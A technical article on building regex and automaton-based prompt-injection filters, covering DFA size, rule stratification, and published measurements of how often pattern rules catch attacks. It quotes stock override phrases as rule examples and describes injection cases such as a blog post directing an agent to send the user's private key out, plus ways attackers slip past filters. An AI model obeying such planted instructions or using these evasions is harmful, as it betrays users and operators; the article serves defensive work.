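In the same tests, the number of rules was a poor predictor of the DFA's size. It took 194 Suricata rules or 175 Snort rules to produce a DFA of roughly a million states, but only 29 Zeek rules. Adding a 21st rule to the Zeek set raised the number of states from 127,839 to 340,279. Default transitions would leave both state counts unchanged because they don't remove states.

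The standard method can miss the smallest D²FA because it never lets default transitions form a loop. A loop is safe if, for every byte, at least one state in it stores its own transition for that byte. Bille, Gørtz and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness and Approximation for Compressing Deterministic Finite Automata*, show that allowing loops can save transitions but makes finding the smallest D²FA NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof uses an alphabet that grows with the problem, so it doesn't directly settle the question for a fixed alphabet of 256 bytes.

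They also prove that the standard method never produces more than one and a half times the minimum number of transitions. If it compresses a table to 10% of its original size, no choice of default transitions could bring it below 6.7%, so large further savings would require another technique. The guarantee applies when all pairs are compared, but not to the faster random method.

Operators must also repeat the compression after every rule change. To avoid this, Quesada and colleagues propose running the original automata side by side and recording where each possible match began. This makes updates easy, but the scan can take time proportional to the square of the text's length, which is a serious drawback when strangers can submit long prompts.

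### Searching for literals first

Hyperscan, a matching library from Intel, avoids building one large automaton. Its compiler splits each regex into fixed strings and the parts between them. The scanner searches for all the strings at once and runs a small automaton for a part only when the strings next to that part have appeared in the right place.

For OpenRouter's forget_instructions rule, a scanner of this kind could search for "forget" and check the rest of the pattern only when it finds that word. Most prompts would never trigger the check. An attacker could trigger it thousands of times by repeating "forget", but the automaton for the rest of the rule is small.

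Snort ran 8.7 times as fast on recorded traffic with Hyperscan as with its previous matcher. Liu and colleagues cite published results in which Hyperscan ran up to 10.3 times as fast as RE2 and 2.3 times as fast as PCRE2, a widely used regex library.

The small automata inside Hyperscan look up most transitions in an ordinary table. Liu and colleagues designed Hyperflex to speed this up with vector instructions, which process many numbers at once. For each possible byte value, the program stores a vector of 64 numbers that gives the next state for each of 64 states. A single instruction selects the right number, which cuts a transition from seven or eight processor cycles to about four. The same instruction can combine the vectors of successive bytes before the current state is known, so the processor can work on two parts of the text at the same time.

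A vector has room for only 64 states, so Hyperflex uses vectors only for a region near the start of the DFA that the scan is unlikely to leave, and uses an ordinary table for all other states. It processes nine characters at a time within the region. It reserves one of the 64 numbers to signal that the scan has left the region. When that happens, the program goes back to the point where the scan left and continues with the ordinary table.

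Hyperflex reached 8.89 gigabits per second on Snort rules and ran 1.17 to 2.27 times as fast as Hyperscan's usual DFA code. Compiling 1,000 rules took about a third longer. The comparison isn't independent, because the team included Intel engineers and Hyperscan's former chief architect. The team also compiled the programs without the C compiler's optimisations, so the difference in normal use could be larger or smaller.

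A prompt filter would gain little from this extra speed. Scanning a 16,000-byte prompt takes about 14 microseconds at 8.89 gigabits per second and about 33 microseconds at less than half that speed, but the language model takes far longer than either to reply.

### What existing libraries offer

Filters that use RE2 or the Rust regex crate, including openhuman and MuleSoft's gateway filter, already benefit from byte classes because both libraries create them automatically. A related Rust package, regex-automata, can build a complete DFA in advance and save it to a file. It also offers a sparse format that takes less memory but makes each transition slower.

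Hyperscan is a C library for Intel-compatible processors, and a separate project called Vectorscan supports other processors. Hyperscan normally reports only where a match ends. A filter that redacts text also needs to know where the match starts, which requires an option that uses more memory and doesn't work with every pattern.

An operator can group rules without a special library by compiling each group separately and running the resulting automata in turn. Common regex libraries don't include D²FAs, hybrid automata or XFAs, though Bille, Gørtz and Pedersen have published their compression code.

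Ordinary code can still reproduce the main advantage of an XFA. If both halves of each gap rule are fixed phrases, an operator can put them into an Aho–Corasick matcher, which many languages provide as a package. The program records where each first half ends. When the matching second half appears, the program checks that it began after that position and, for a limited gap, that the distance is within the limit. Twenty rules with unlimited gaps then need a few hundred states and twenty stored positions.

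## Dividing rules by priority

Rule stratification divides a rule set into strata by priority and compiles each stratum into its own DFA. A prompt filter might have a critical stratum for leaked keys and well-known jailbreaks, a standard stratum for common injection phrases, and an optional stratum for weak signals such as "act as if". As with grouping by interaction, rules in different DFAs can't multiply each other's states. But the operator assigns rules to strata by importance, regardless of how this affects table size.

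The main arguments for dividing rules by priority are that it makes the tables smaller, saves work once a critical rule has matched, and lets an operator drop minor rules when time or memory runs short. Separating the meanings of "priority" first makes these arguments easier to test.

### Three meanings of priority

Priority can decide which rule a filter reports when several match. Lexers, the programs that split source code into words and symbols for a compiler, use priority in this way. In many programming languages, `if` matches both the keyword pattern and the pattern for variable names. The lexer generators Lex and Flex choose the longest match and, if two patterns match the same text, the one listed first. The DFA state reached after reading `if` accepts both patterns, but the generator keeps only the keyword's label when the keyword pattern is listed first.

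A prompt filter can apply rules of different priority with one automaton in one pass. Suppose "ignore previous instructions" blocks a request and "previous instructions" only flags it. When the longer phrase appears, both matches end at the same letter, so one state has both labels, and the compiler can delete the weaker one. If two matches end at different places, the filter can store the most severe action so far in a variable.

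Rules can also run in order of priority, so that the filter can stop before it reaches the minor ones. This requires separate automata, because a combined DFA runs all its rules at once.

Finally, priority can determine which rules the filter drops under heavy load or a memory limit. This also requires separate automata, because the filter cannot delete a single rule from a finished table.

### What the split saves in states

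If four of the earlier twenty rules of the form "A, then anything, then B" are critical, six standard and ten optional, the formula 2ᵏ + 1 gives 17, 65 and 1,025 states for the three priority levels. The total is 1,107 states, compared with 1,048,577 for a single DFA. It is so much smaller because splitting the rules adds the DFAs' sizes instead of multiplying them.

Any other split would also do this, and most would do it better. The table compares several splits, again assuming 1,024 bytes per state and no shared beginnings.

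| Division of the twenty rules | Look-ups per byte | States, one symbol per phrase | States, ten letters per phrase | Memory, ten letters per phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DFA | 1 | 1,048,577 | about 190 million | 194 GB |
| By priority: 4, 6, 10 | 3 | 1,107 | 97,299 | 100 MB |
| Nearly equal: 7, 7, 6 | 3 | 323 | 19,907 | 20 MB |
| By priority, optional stratum halved: 4, 6, 5, 5 | 4 | 148 | 7,060 | 7 MB |
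| Equal: 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 132 | 5,892 | 6 MB |

Nearly equal groups need less than a third as many states as the priority strata, with the same three look-ups per byte. The optional stratum accounts for 1,025 of the strata's 1,107 states. Moving one rule from there to the critical stratum would remove 512 states and add only 16. But sorting rules by importance does nothing to keep the groups equal, and most operators probably have few critical rules and many minor ones.

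Dividing rules by priority can also group rules that need many states when combined. In OpenRouter's list, most of the growth in states comes from identity_hijack. If an operator ranked that rule, dan_jailbreak and ten rules without gaps as critical, the DFA for critical rules would still need about 55,000 states. Giving identity_hijack its own DFA would avoid most of them.

The table also shows that if the operator divides the rules by priority and then splits the optional stratum in half, the total falls to 148 states, almost as few as with four equal groups. Each group still contains rules of only one priority, but the filter does one more look-up per byte.

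Dividing fixed phrases by priority saves no states. Splitting the earlier list of 1,000 phrases among three Aho–Corasick automata can add two states, and it triples the number of look-ups.

### What early exit saves in time

Suppose a filter runs the critical, standard and optional strata in order and stops after the first stratum with a match. If 1% of prompts match a critical rule and the rest match nothing, the filter makes an average of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 2.98 passes per prompt. Stopping early therefore reduces the work by less than 1%.

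Three-quarters of all prompts would have to stop at the critical stratum to halve the average to 1.5 passes. That might happen when many crude attacks arrive at once, but not on an ordinary day. Early exit doesn't improve the worst case either, because an attacker can slow the filter by sending text that matches no rule.

The developers of a much older filter, the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), reached a similar conclusion. CRS is a collection of rules for web application firewalls, which screen requests to a website. Its early blocking option lets the firewall reject a request after checking the headers, before running the rules for the body. OWASP CRS's *New feature spotlight* (2024) assumes that attacks are 5% of traffic and that the header rules catch half of them. Early blocking then avoids running the body rules on 2.5% of requests, which the post acknowledges usually isn't much.

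Early exit is more useful when the later checks are slow. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes software that manages the memory and safety checks of AI agents. Its scanner has six tiers, ordered from fastest to slowest. About 200 regexes run first, in less than a millisecond, followed by statistical checks and then by trained models, which take about 100 milliseconds. The scanner stops when a tier detects an attack with high confidence.

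If checking stops at the regexes for 1% of prompts, skipping the models saves an average of about one millisecond per prompt. Skipping later DFAs saves about a thousandth of that. At three nanoseconds per look-up, one pass over a 16,000-character prompt takes about 50 microseconds, so skipping two passes for 1% of prompts saves an average of about one microsecond per prompt.

ElephantBroker's tiers divide checks by method and by how much computation they need. All 200 regexes are in the same tier, however serious the attacks they are meant to detect, so the design doesn't support dividing the regexes themselves. Lupascu and Lupascu, who founded the company behind the software, tested whether the scanner detects known injection patterns, but did not measure how much time the tier order saves.

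### Advancing all strata together

A filter can run all its strata in a single pass over the text. It keeps a current state for each DFA and, for every byte, makes one look-up in each table. This suits text that arrives in chunks, because the filter only has to save three state numbers between chunks, compared with one for a single DFA.

The processor still does three look-ups per byte. The look-ups don't depend on one another, so it can overlap them to some extent, and three strata may take less than three times as long as one. But the tables now have to share the processor's cache. With ten-letter phrases, 28 byte classes and two bytes per entry, the critical stratum's table takes 33 KB, which may fit in the fastest cache. The optional stratum's table needs four-byte entries and takes about 10 MB. In separate passes, the critical table can stay in the cache for its whole pass.

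Early exit also works differently in a joint scan. Suppose critical rules block a request and optional rules only flag it. If an optional rule matches halfway through the text, the filter can't stop, because a critical phrase may follow. It can stop running the optional DFA if one flag is enough, but it has to run the others until a critical rule matches or the text ends. If every rule blocks, the filter can stop at the first match from any stratum, but it may then report a minor rule when the text also contains a serious attack.

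### When the order changes the verdict

The order of the strata does not affect the verdict if the strictest result always wins. Lupascu and Lupascu use this principle in a separate set of checks on what an agent is about to do. The operator gives each kind of action, such as spending money or changing code, a minimum level of oversight. The levels run from free permission through logging and human approval to an unconditional block. The software applies this minimum or the result of the safety checks, whichever is stricter. A code change that passes every check still needs human approval if that is the operator's minimum for code changes.

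Later checks can therefore tighten a verdict but never relax it. Because a maximum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, such a filter can check its strata in any order. It can also stop as soon as the verdict is "block", since no later result could be stricter.

This pattern fails when a lower-priority rule makes an exception to a higher-priority one. Suppose a critical rule blocks "root access", and a standard rule makes an exception for "root access denied", a phrase that people may paste from an error message. A filter that stops after the critical match never reaches the exception, so it blocks the harmless question. The exception has to run before the rule it modifies or together with it.

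Running the exception earlier creates another risk. If it switches the rule off for the whole prompt, an attacker can include "root access denied" once and then write "root access" freely. An exception should cancel only the match it overlaps. Compiling the exception into the rule does this, and the order in which they run no longer matters.

Rule priority can also limit who may write exceptions. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, rather than the text of the prompt. An operator sets fixed baseline rules, which deny access to stored credentials and forbid irreversible system commands, among other things. For each task, a language model drafts further rules from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content, and the user confirms them. ClawGuard checks the baseline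 first, and a task rule can't override it. If a task rule allows access to `~/.ssh/`, a folder that usually contains private login keys, the baseline still blocks the call.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise some blog posts, and one post contains instructions to send the user's private key to an outside server. The agent tries to do this with a shell command. A task rule blocks the command because the task doesn't require shell commands, and a baseline rule blocks it because it reads the key folder.

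In ClawGuard, the baseline is binding because a deny pattern beats an allow pattern whenever both match, and because users can't edit the baseline. Checking all the rules at once would give the same verdict as checking the baseline first. If the rules were compiled into a DFA, labels alone could enforce this precedence. Separate tables for the baseline and the task rules would still be practical, since the baseline stays the same while the task rules change with every task. The operator could compile the baseline once, and the system would only have to compile a small table for each task.

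ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks stopped across five language models from 56.67% to 86.67% on a benchmark of malicious skill files, a type of file that extends what an agent can do. The test covered the whole system, which also uses a language model to inspect skill files, so the result doesn't show how much the baseline rules contributed.

### Reports that the filter never makes

A filter that stops early reports only the matches it has found so far. OWASP CRS considers this the main benefit of early blocking, because firewall logs can contain more alerts than anyone can read. But the missing alerts can be a nuisance for an operator who is still adjusting the rules. If a harmless prompt matches both a critical and an optional rule, the log shows only the critical match. The operator corrects that rule, and the same prompt then fails on the optional one, so each stratum can add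 another round of corrections.

CRS normally gives each match a score and blocks a request when the total reaches a threshold. According to an upgrade guide from OWASP CRS (2026), the firewall also logs requests that score above zero but below the threshold by default. The guide describes these entries as essential for tuning. Early blocking doesn't affect them, because a request that stays below the threshold still goes through all the rules.

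Scoring makes it riskier to skip a stratum entirely. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* describes how the firewall keeps a separate score for each level of rules and adds them up before it decides. If a prompt filter has a threshold of 5, and a standard match adds 3 points and an optional match adds 2, the filter blocks a prompt with one of each only if it runs both strata. It can safely stop early once the total reaches 5, because later matches can't lower the total.

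Warnings can also affect later messages. If ElephantBroker's checks on agent actions produce three warnings within five conversation turns, the software switches to a stricter setting and has a language model review ambiguous actions. This is meant to stop someone from gradually probing the limits. The safeguard wouldn't work if the filter skipped the rules that produce the warnings.

### Skipping strata to save time or memory

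An operator might let a filter skip the optional rules when traffic is heavy. An attacker could then create heavy traffic, for example by sending many long but harmless prompts, and send an injection that only an optional rule would catch. Timeouts have the same weakness if they let prompts through before the scan finishes.

With DFAs, skipping one of three strata saves only about 50 microseconds on a 16,000-character prompt, so there is little reason to take this risk. A service that can't keep up would do better to queue or reject some requests than to skip rules.

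Memory limits are less dangerous, because the operator decides which tables to load before any prompt arrives. An attacker can't cause the gap left by an unloaded table, though repeated attempts may reveal it. In the example with ten-letter phrases, leaving out the optional stratum reduces memory from 100 MB to about 4 MB. Splitting that stratum in half instead reduces memory to 7 MB and keeps all twenty rules, so an operator should try splitting before giving up any protection.

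A similar decision arises when part of a filter is missing or broken. If the software for a scanning tier isn't installed, ElephantBroker logs a warning and continues without that tier. Traefik's *From Regex to GPU* (2026) describes the opposite policy for a gateway that runs several model-based checks in parallel. An error in any check makes the request fail. This prevents prompts from getting through when a check fails, but anyone who can overload one check can stop the service for everybody.

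### Containing changes and failures

Separate strata make rule changes safer. If an operator adds an experimental rule to the optional stratum, the compiler rebuilds only that table. The critical table doesn't change, so the operator doesn't have to test it again. Grouping rules by interaction also limits rebuilding, but it may put a new rule in a group that contains critical rules.

Strata also limit the damage when a new optional rule makes the number of states explode. Only the optional stratum fails to compile, not the whole update as with a single DFA, and the operator can run that stratum as a lazy DFA until somebody rewrites the rule. A hostile text might slow that part of the scan, but the critical rules would keep their fixed number of look-ups per byte.

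These benefits do come from dividing rules by priority, or at least from separating stable rules from experimental ones. Splitting the rules into four equal groups would use less memory, but any group might contain a critical rule.

### Levels that an operator chooses in advance

CRS has used a form of stratification, called paranoia levels, for about ten years. The levels began as a 2016 OWASP project for version 3.0 of the rule set, from which the developers had removed some rules to reduce false alarms.

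OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels, each including all the rules of the levels below it. Rules at level 1 hardly ever cause a false alarm. Level 4 detects almost every attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic, and correcting its false alarms can take many weeks. The guide's example company policy uses level 1 for systems without personal data, level 2 for those with names and addresses, and level 3 for those with financial data.

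The levels rank rules by how often they are likely to raise false alarms, not by the severity of the attacks they detect. A rule that detects a devastating attack belongs at level 4 if it also matches a lot of ordinary traffic. Prompt filters need this distinction too. The phrase "root access" may point to a serious attack, but most people who type it are probably asking about their own computers. It would therefore be near the bottom of a ranking by false alarms, even if its severity were critical.

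Operators can test a higher level before they let it block anything. With a blocking level of 1 and an executing level of 2, the firewall runs the level 2 rules and logs their matches, but the matches don't count towards the blocking score. The operator uses the log to find false alarms and writes exclusions that disable the rules behind them, either completely or only for certain parts of a request, and then raises the blocking level. The guide advises against temporarily raising the score threshold instead, which is simpler but would let through attacks that the firewall used to block.

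A prompt filter can do all this with a single DFA. The operator chooses the level before the scan, so the compiler can combine the selected rules and label those on trial "log only". The filter needs separate tables only if the level changes between requests. OWASP CRS mentions applying a lower level to domestic traffic than to foreign traffic, and moving a user from level 1 to level 2 after the first match. Both leave openings, since an attacker can use a domestic server, and someone whose first attempt matches no level 1 rule never reaches level 2.

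### Choosing one automaton before the scan

All the strata in these examples have to read the same text. A filter can avoid this when the applicable rules are known in advance. Ilchev, Kiskinov and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Ultrametric Convergence of Guarded Automata and Applications to Structural Input Validation* for programs that pass values to a database. They would compile a separate minimal DFA for each API endpoint (an address that accepts one kind of request) instead of one large DFA for the entire database.

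Each request needs only the DFA for its own endpoint. The table sizes add instead of multiplying, and the scan still makes one look-up per byte. If the twenty rules from the earlier example belonged to four endpoints, five to each, they would need 132 states and one look-up per byte instead of four. However, a rule that applies at every endpoint would have to be in every table, which would reduce the saving.

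Ilchev and colleagues use their automata to recognise valid input rather than attacks. Each automaton accepts values with brackets nested up to a fixed depth. For a depth of four, they calculate 10 states with one kind of bracket and 162 with three, not counting states for the text inside the brackets. An endpoint that needs only one kind of bracket can therefore have a much smaller table. They expect the tables to fit in the processor's fastest cache, but they give no measurements.

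A prompt filter could choose its automaton by the source of the text. Traefik's sample configuration applies injection rules to chat messages and a card number rule to payment fields. One injection rule looks for "ignore", then "previous", "above" or "prior", then "instructions" or "prompt", with gaps of any length between them. Another looks for "you are now" followed at any distance by "new", "different" or "unrestricted". Before either rule matches, the first can be at three stages and the second at two, which gives six combinations. A single DFA that also searched for card numbers would need six copies of the card number states. Using separate DFAs for chat messages and payment fields avoids this duplication.

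The drawback is that people can type anything into a chat message, so with the sample rules, a card number typed there would reach the model unmasked. To catch it, the filter must also search chat messages for card numbers, either with the combined DFA or with a second look-up per byte.

### How the schemes compare

The schemes differ in what they divide the rules by and in which rules a request meets.

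| Scheme | Rules divided by | Rules that run on a request |
|---|---|---|
| Core Rule Set | Expected false alarms | All rules up to the chosen level, unless early blocking applies |
| ElephantBroker's scanner | Cost of the method | Each active tier in turn, until one is confident of an attack |
| ClawGuard | Who sets the rule | The baseline, then the task rules if the baseline doesn't block the call |
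| Ilchev and colleagues | API endpoint | Only the DFA for that endpoint |

Only the endpoint proposal is meant to limit state explosion, and it doesn't use priority. None of the four includes a measurement of the savings from dividing the rules, so the case for strata in a prompt filter rests on calculations like those above. An operator can check them by compiling the same rules grouped by priority and grouped by interaction, comparing the number of states, and timing both versions on a sample of logged prompts. The sample would also show how many attacks the service would miss by skipping the optional rules.

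## What a pattern can and cannot detect in a prompt

A DFA determines exactly whether a text contains a string that matches one of its rules, but an operator usually wants to know whether the text is an attack. These two questions are almost the same for a leaked access key, but they can have different answers for an injected instruction.

The usual argument against relying on a rule list has three premises: a text is an injection because of its effect on the model, an attacker can word the same intent in endlessly many ways, and harmless text may contain a forbidden phrase, for example by quoting it. Each premise is largely right but needs qualification, and the argument fails for some kinds of rule.

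### Wording and effect

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested indirect injections against OpenClaw, an AI agent running on a real server with test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. An attack counted as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The presence of an instruction in an email or file was not enough.

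By this standard, the same text can succeed as an attack on one model and fail on another, so a DFA that reads only the text can't predict the outcome. Of fifty attacks hidden in a local document, none succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 and half succeeded against GLM-5. The channel also mattered. All fifteen attacks through group chats succeeded against all five models, probably in part because OpenClaw passed strangers' messages to the model in the same role as the user's own.

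A filter doesn't have to predict whether an injection would succeed, because most operators want to block attempts either way. Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, tested a defence for a programming tutor whose students try to extract complete solutions. The defence let 171 of 369 injections (46%) through, but none of them produced a solution. The model provider's own safety system rejected 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100.

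*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tests whether a text functions as an instruction to a model rather than as a description, quotation or explanation. This test suits a filter better because the result doesn't depend on which model reads the text. But the result does depend on context, which a pattern for a three-word phrase doesn't check. The phrase "ignore previous instructions" is legitimate when a user types it after changing her mind about a draft, but it is an attack when hidden in a CV.

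### One intent, many wordings

A DFA can match infinitely many wordings, for example through a pattern that allows a gap of any length. If a service limits the length of prompts, the set of possible prompts is finite. Every finite set is a regular language, so in theory some DFA accepts exactly those prompts that a panel of experts would call injections. However, nobody could list all those prompts or store its transition table. In practice, the difficulty is writing patterns that match most attacks without matching much ordinary text.

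A list of patterns detects more attacks when attackers follow known examples closely. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the regex rules of prompt-shield, its author's own open-source detector, on several public collections. The rules detected 978 of 1,000 attacks on an email assistant, most of which openly told the model to override its instructions. In a collection from the company deepset, where most attacks are paraphrases, the same rules detected 1 of 60.

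On three other benchmarks, with 8,276 attacks in total, the rules detected 63%. The rate varied greatly with the type of attack:

| Type of attack | Average detection rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data elsewhere | about 99% | 95.8% and 100% |
| Explicit instruction to override | about 92% | 78.5% and 100% |
| Indirect injection without override phrases | about 37% | 11.7% and 75.4% |

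An attack that sends data elsewhere usually has to include something concrete, such as a web address or an account number. The hardest injections to detect read like ordinary tasks. Munirathinam concludes that pattern matching can detect at most 35% to 45% of these. One rule set with results ranging from 12% to 75% doesn't support such a precise limit, but it is plausible that these injections are hard to detect because they lack distinctive words for a pattern to match.

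Other lists also miss most attacks. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports that 75 handwritten regexes found 14.1% of the attacks in its test set, although 99.2% of the texts they flagged were attacks. The 30 regexes in the first layer of Maiorano's defence stopped 112 of the 369 injections on their own, or about 30%. They took 0.03 milliseconds per question and blocked none of the 111 harmless ones.

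One of these regexes, `give.*full.*solution`, requires three words so that "give me a hint" doesn't match. It would still match "Can you give me a full explanation of why my solution fails?", which a student might well ask. The test used only 111 harmless questions, all synthetic, and its result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.7%.

### Harmless text that matches

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a search for 3,721 typical injection phrases in a month of issues, comments and proposed changes on GitHub. After the researchers removed text by repository owners and the output of AI review tools, 123 candidates remained. A manual check ruled out all but seven. Of the 116 ruled out, 53 were ordinary English that happened to contain a phrase such as "new instructions", 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks,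 and 12 were tests of injection detectors and similar tools.

These figures don't give a false-positive rate, because they leave out the harmless texts that matched nothing. For a month of text on such a large site, 116 false alarms is few, but real attacks that matched the list were even rarer. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, about half the matches (15,387 of 31,206) were genuine. The location of a phrase can be better evidence than its wording. The researchers accepted every match in HTTP response headers, because such phrases have no normal use there.

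*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) explains that a detector can score well on attacks and everyday text and still block many realistic prompts. The NotInject benchmark collects harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks. The regex rules in prompt-shield flagged only 3 of its 339 texts, so an isolated trigger word rarely set them off. But they flagged 56 of 176 harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents, apparently because they treat many administrative requests as suspicious. A company whose users manage servers could therefore see many more false alarms than these rules produce on NotInject.

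### Where the form is enough

A filter doesn't have to infer intent from wording when the operator's policy concerns the string itself. If no access key may reach the model, it doesn't matter why somebody included one. The defence in LivePI masks bearer tokens, several companies' keys and assignments such as `password = ...` in tool output. Such patterns also match expired keys and samples from manuals, but most operators would accept that.

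A pattern can also detect control tokens, the special markers that separate the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply. Ordinary users seldom have a reason to type them. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) recommends a regex that stops an agent before it sends text containing such a marker to the model. An exact match is unambiguous. The study calls the check necessary but not sufficient, since a model may also respond to imitations in other formats, and no finite list covers them all.

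An operator can also plant a string that has no legitimate use, such as a canary token, which is a random string in the system prompt. If the token appears in the model's output, the prompt has leaked, and if it appears in a later input, somebody has probably obtained a copy. Munirathinam applies the idea to tools by adding decoys with names such as `admin_shell`, which no legitimate task requires, and claims that a call to a decoy identifies an injection with 100% precision. This is an assumption, because a model might call the wrong tool by mistake, and the only evidence so far is twenty software tests. A decoy's name in a prompt is weaker evidence than a call, since a developer may be asking about the tool list.

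Rules for known attack strings also work as long as attackers copy them.

### Normalisation

Normalisation lets a filter find forbidden phrases in unusual spellings and encodings. The steps in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) include Unicode folding, collapsing repeated whitespace, and decoding Base64 and URL encodings. NFKD, one of Unicode's standard normalisation forms, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones and splits é into an e and a separate accent, which the filter can then delete. It doesn't convert look-alikes such as Cyrillic letters, so a filter needs a separate table for those.

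Each step can also remove information that a rule needs. Lowercasing erases the difference between DAN and the name Dan, and it prevents the pattern for Amazon keys from matching, because that pattern requires capitals. In Portuguese, deleting accents merges *avó* (grandmother) with *avô* (grandfather). A filter should therefore keep the original text and scan more than one version of it.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) describes a rule engine with seven decoders that checks 93 regexes against four views of each input: the original, a normalised version, one with repeated characters compressed, and one in lower case. Running the patterns one by one takes 372 searches per input, while a single DFA for all of them would take four passes. The engine's median time was 0.63 milliseconds. If a match in any view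 counts, adding a view can only add matches, both correct and false.

The alternative is to compile the variants into the automaton, which adds states instead of passes. Substituted letters require few states. A twenty-letter phrase with three forms of each letter has about 3.5 billion spellings, but an automaton can find them all with 21 states if each form is a single byte and stands for only one letter.

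Encodings need many more states. Each Base64 character carries six bits, and a byte has eight, so an automaton that reads Base64 directly has to keep track of the bits left over from earlier characters. There can be zero, two, four or six leftover bits, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 possibilities for each original state. A rule set with 2,000 states could grow to 170,000. If the filter decodes the passage first, it needs only one more pass, over a text that is a quarter shorter. A pass takes so little time that scanning the decoded text separately is usually the better choice.

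A filter that redacts text has to record where each character in a normalised view came from, so that it can find the matched words in the original. Normalisation recovers disguised versions of phrases already on the list, but it does not help detect paraphrases.

### The audit of a layered defence

The engine with 93 regexes is part of CASCADE, a defence for systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to find and call external tools. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş developed CASCADE and then audited their own evaluation, decision by decision. Their test set has 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless texts.

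The regexes cover seven categories, including direct injection, jailbreaks, prompt leakage and data exfiltration. The engine also searches for fifty other terms, and it gives weak signals less weight if the text contains a word that suggests ordinary work, such as "debug" or "explain". It then flags the input or lets it through. CASCADE's full pipeline also compares the input with stored examples, and can allow it, refer it to a person, or block it.

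| What the audit measured | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine alone, all 5,000 texts | 61.05% | 6.05% |
| Rule engine alone, 1,255 distinct standalone texts | 43.48% | 6.01% |
| The pipeline's own rule module | 83.53% | 52.66% |
| Pipeline, counting referrals and blocks | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Pipeline, counting only blocks | 0.80% | 1.51% |

The 61% detection rate is too favourable, because about two-thirds of the test texts are inside one of five fixed frames that imitate tool calls. Each of the four frames used for attacks contains its own suspicious phrase, while the frame used for harmless texts contains none. A rule that checks only the frame finds 72.84% of all attacks with no false alarms, which beats the 93 regexes. On distinct texts without frames, the engine's detection rate drops to 43%. Even that may be too high, because Abasıkeleş-Turgut and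 Gümüş developed the system on the same data.

One frame contains an encoded trigger word. The engine has a decoder for that encoding but flagged only 449 of the frame's 826 attacks, presumably because the decoded word wasn't enough on its own to raise a flag.

The third row shows how often a rule set can flag harmless text. The pipeline's rule module turned out to be different from the engine the team had tested separately. The pipeline's module flagged all 747 harmless texts in the tool-call frame, but only 54 of the 774 without it. The frame evidently triggered the module, even though it is the normal form of the traffic that CASCADE is supposed to protect.

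The last two rows describe the same run. If a referral counts as a detection, the pipeline finds nearly all the attacks and has a false-positive rate of 11.70%. If only a block counts, the false-positive rate falls to 1.51%, but the pipeline stops almost nothing. It referred 68.5% of all inputs to a person, a workload few services could handle. A published false-positive rate therefore means little without saying what counts as positive. The rule engine, used alone, avoids this problem because its flag is the final decision.

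CASCADE blocked 23 harmless inputs, all of which failed a check that was intended for the output of tools but also ran on the first hundred characters of each input. The check looks for the formats of actual keys, which identify a secret, and also for words such as "password" and "token", which only indicate the topic. One of the blocked inputs was a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

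The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common attacks are. About 70% of the texts in the test set are attacks, so 96% of the rule engine's flags were correct. If only one input in a thousand were an attack, 100,000 inputs would contain 100 attacks. The engine would flag about 61 of them and about 6,000 harmless texts, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. An operator who blocks every match needs a false-positive rate much lower than 6%.

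### Patterns followed by a check on actions

The defence in LivePI starts with deterministic pattern matching and doesn't rely on it alone. The first layer runs before the model reads the prompt. It looks for six families of patterns:

- instructions to ignore or replace earlier instructions
- requests for hidden prompts or secrets, or to switch off safety rules
- claims to be an administrator or another authority
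- attempts to send secrets to an outside address
- suspicious instructions in hidden parts of a web page
- field names in structured data that refer to overrides or system prompts

For each match, the layer records the rule, the position, a short excerpt and a severity score. It combines the scores into a verdict of allow, review or block.

Several of the benchmark's attacks contain little text that such patterns can match. One type places the malicious task at the end of an ordinary checklist, and another includes a fake record of earlier approvals. Attacks through code repositories put the harmful behaviour in a program, so the prompt may contain no suspicious text at all.

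A second layer therefore checks each tool call before the agent executes it. Fixed rules can check tool calls more easily because each call has a name and arguments in a known structure. A rule can recognise a command that changes the firewall regardless of what text led the model to issue it.

With both layers and seven custom rules, the share of successful attacks on an agent using GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to 0%. During ordinary tasks, the defence sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. The result doesn't show how much the pattern layer contributed. The custom rules also cover the same things the benchmark's attacks target, such as wallets, email and firewalls, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence of general protection.

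### Beyond exact phrases

Munirathinam proposes seven detection techniques, including the decoy tools, and has implemented four. The technique closest to a rule list uses a method from biology for comparing DNA or protein sequences. It aligns the input with 187 known attack phrases and gives three points for an identical word and two for a listed synonym. It subtracts one point for any other substitution and for each extra or missing word.

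This raised detection on the deepset collection from 1 to 14 of 60 attacks, with no new false alarms among its 56 harmless texts. On NotInject, false alarms rose from 3 to 13 of 339. An attacker who has read the published synonym list can choose other words, and the detector found none of the attacks in a small test of this kind. A DFA could include the synonyms as alternatives, but tolerating extra and missing words could greatly increase the number of states.

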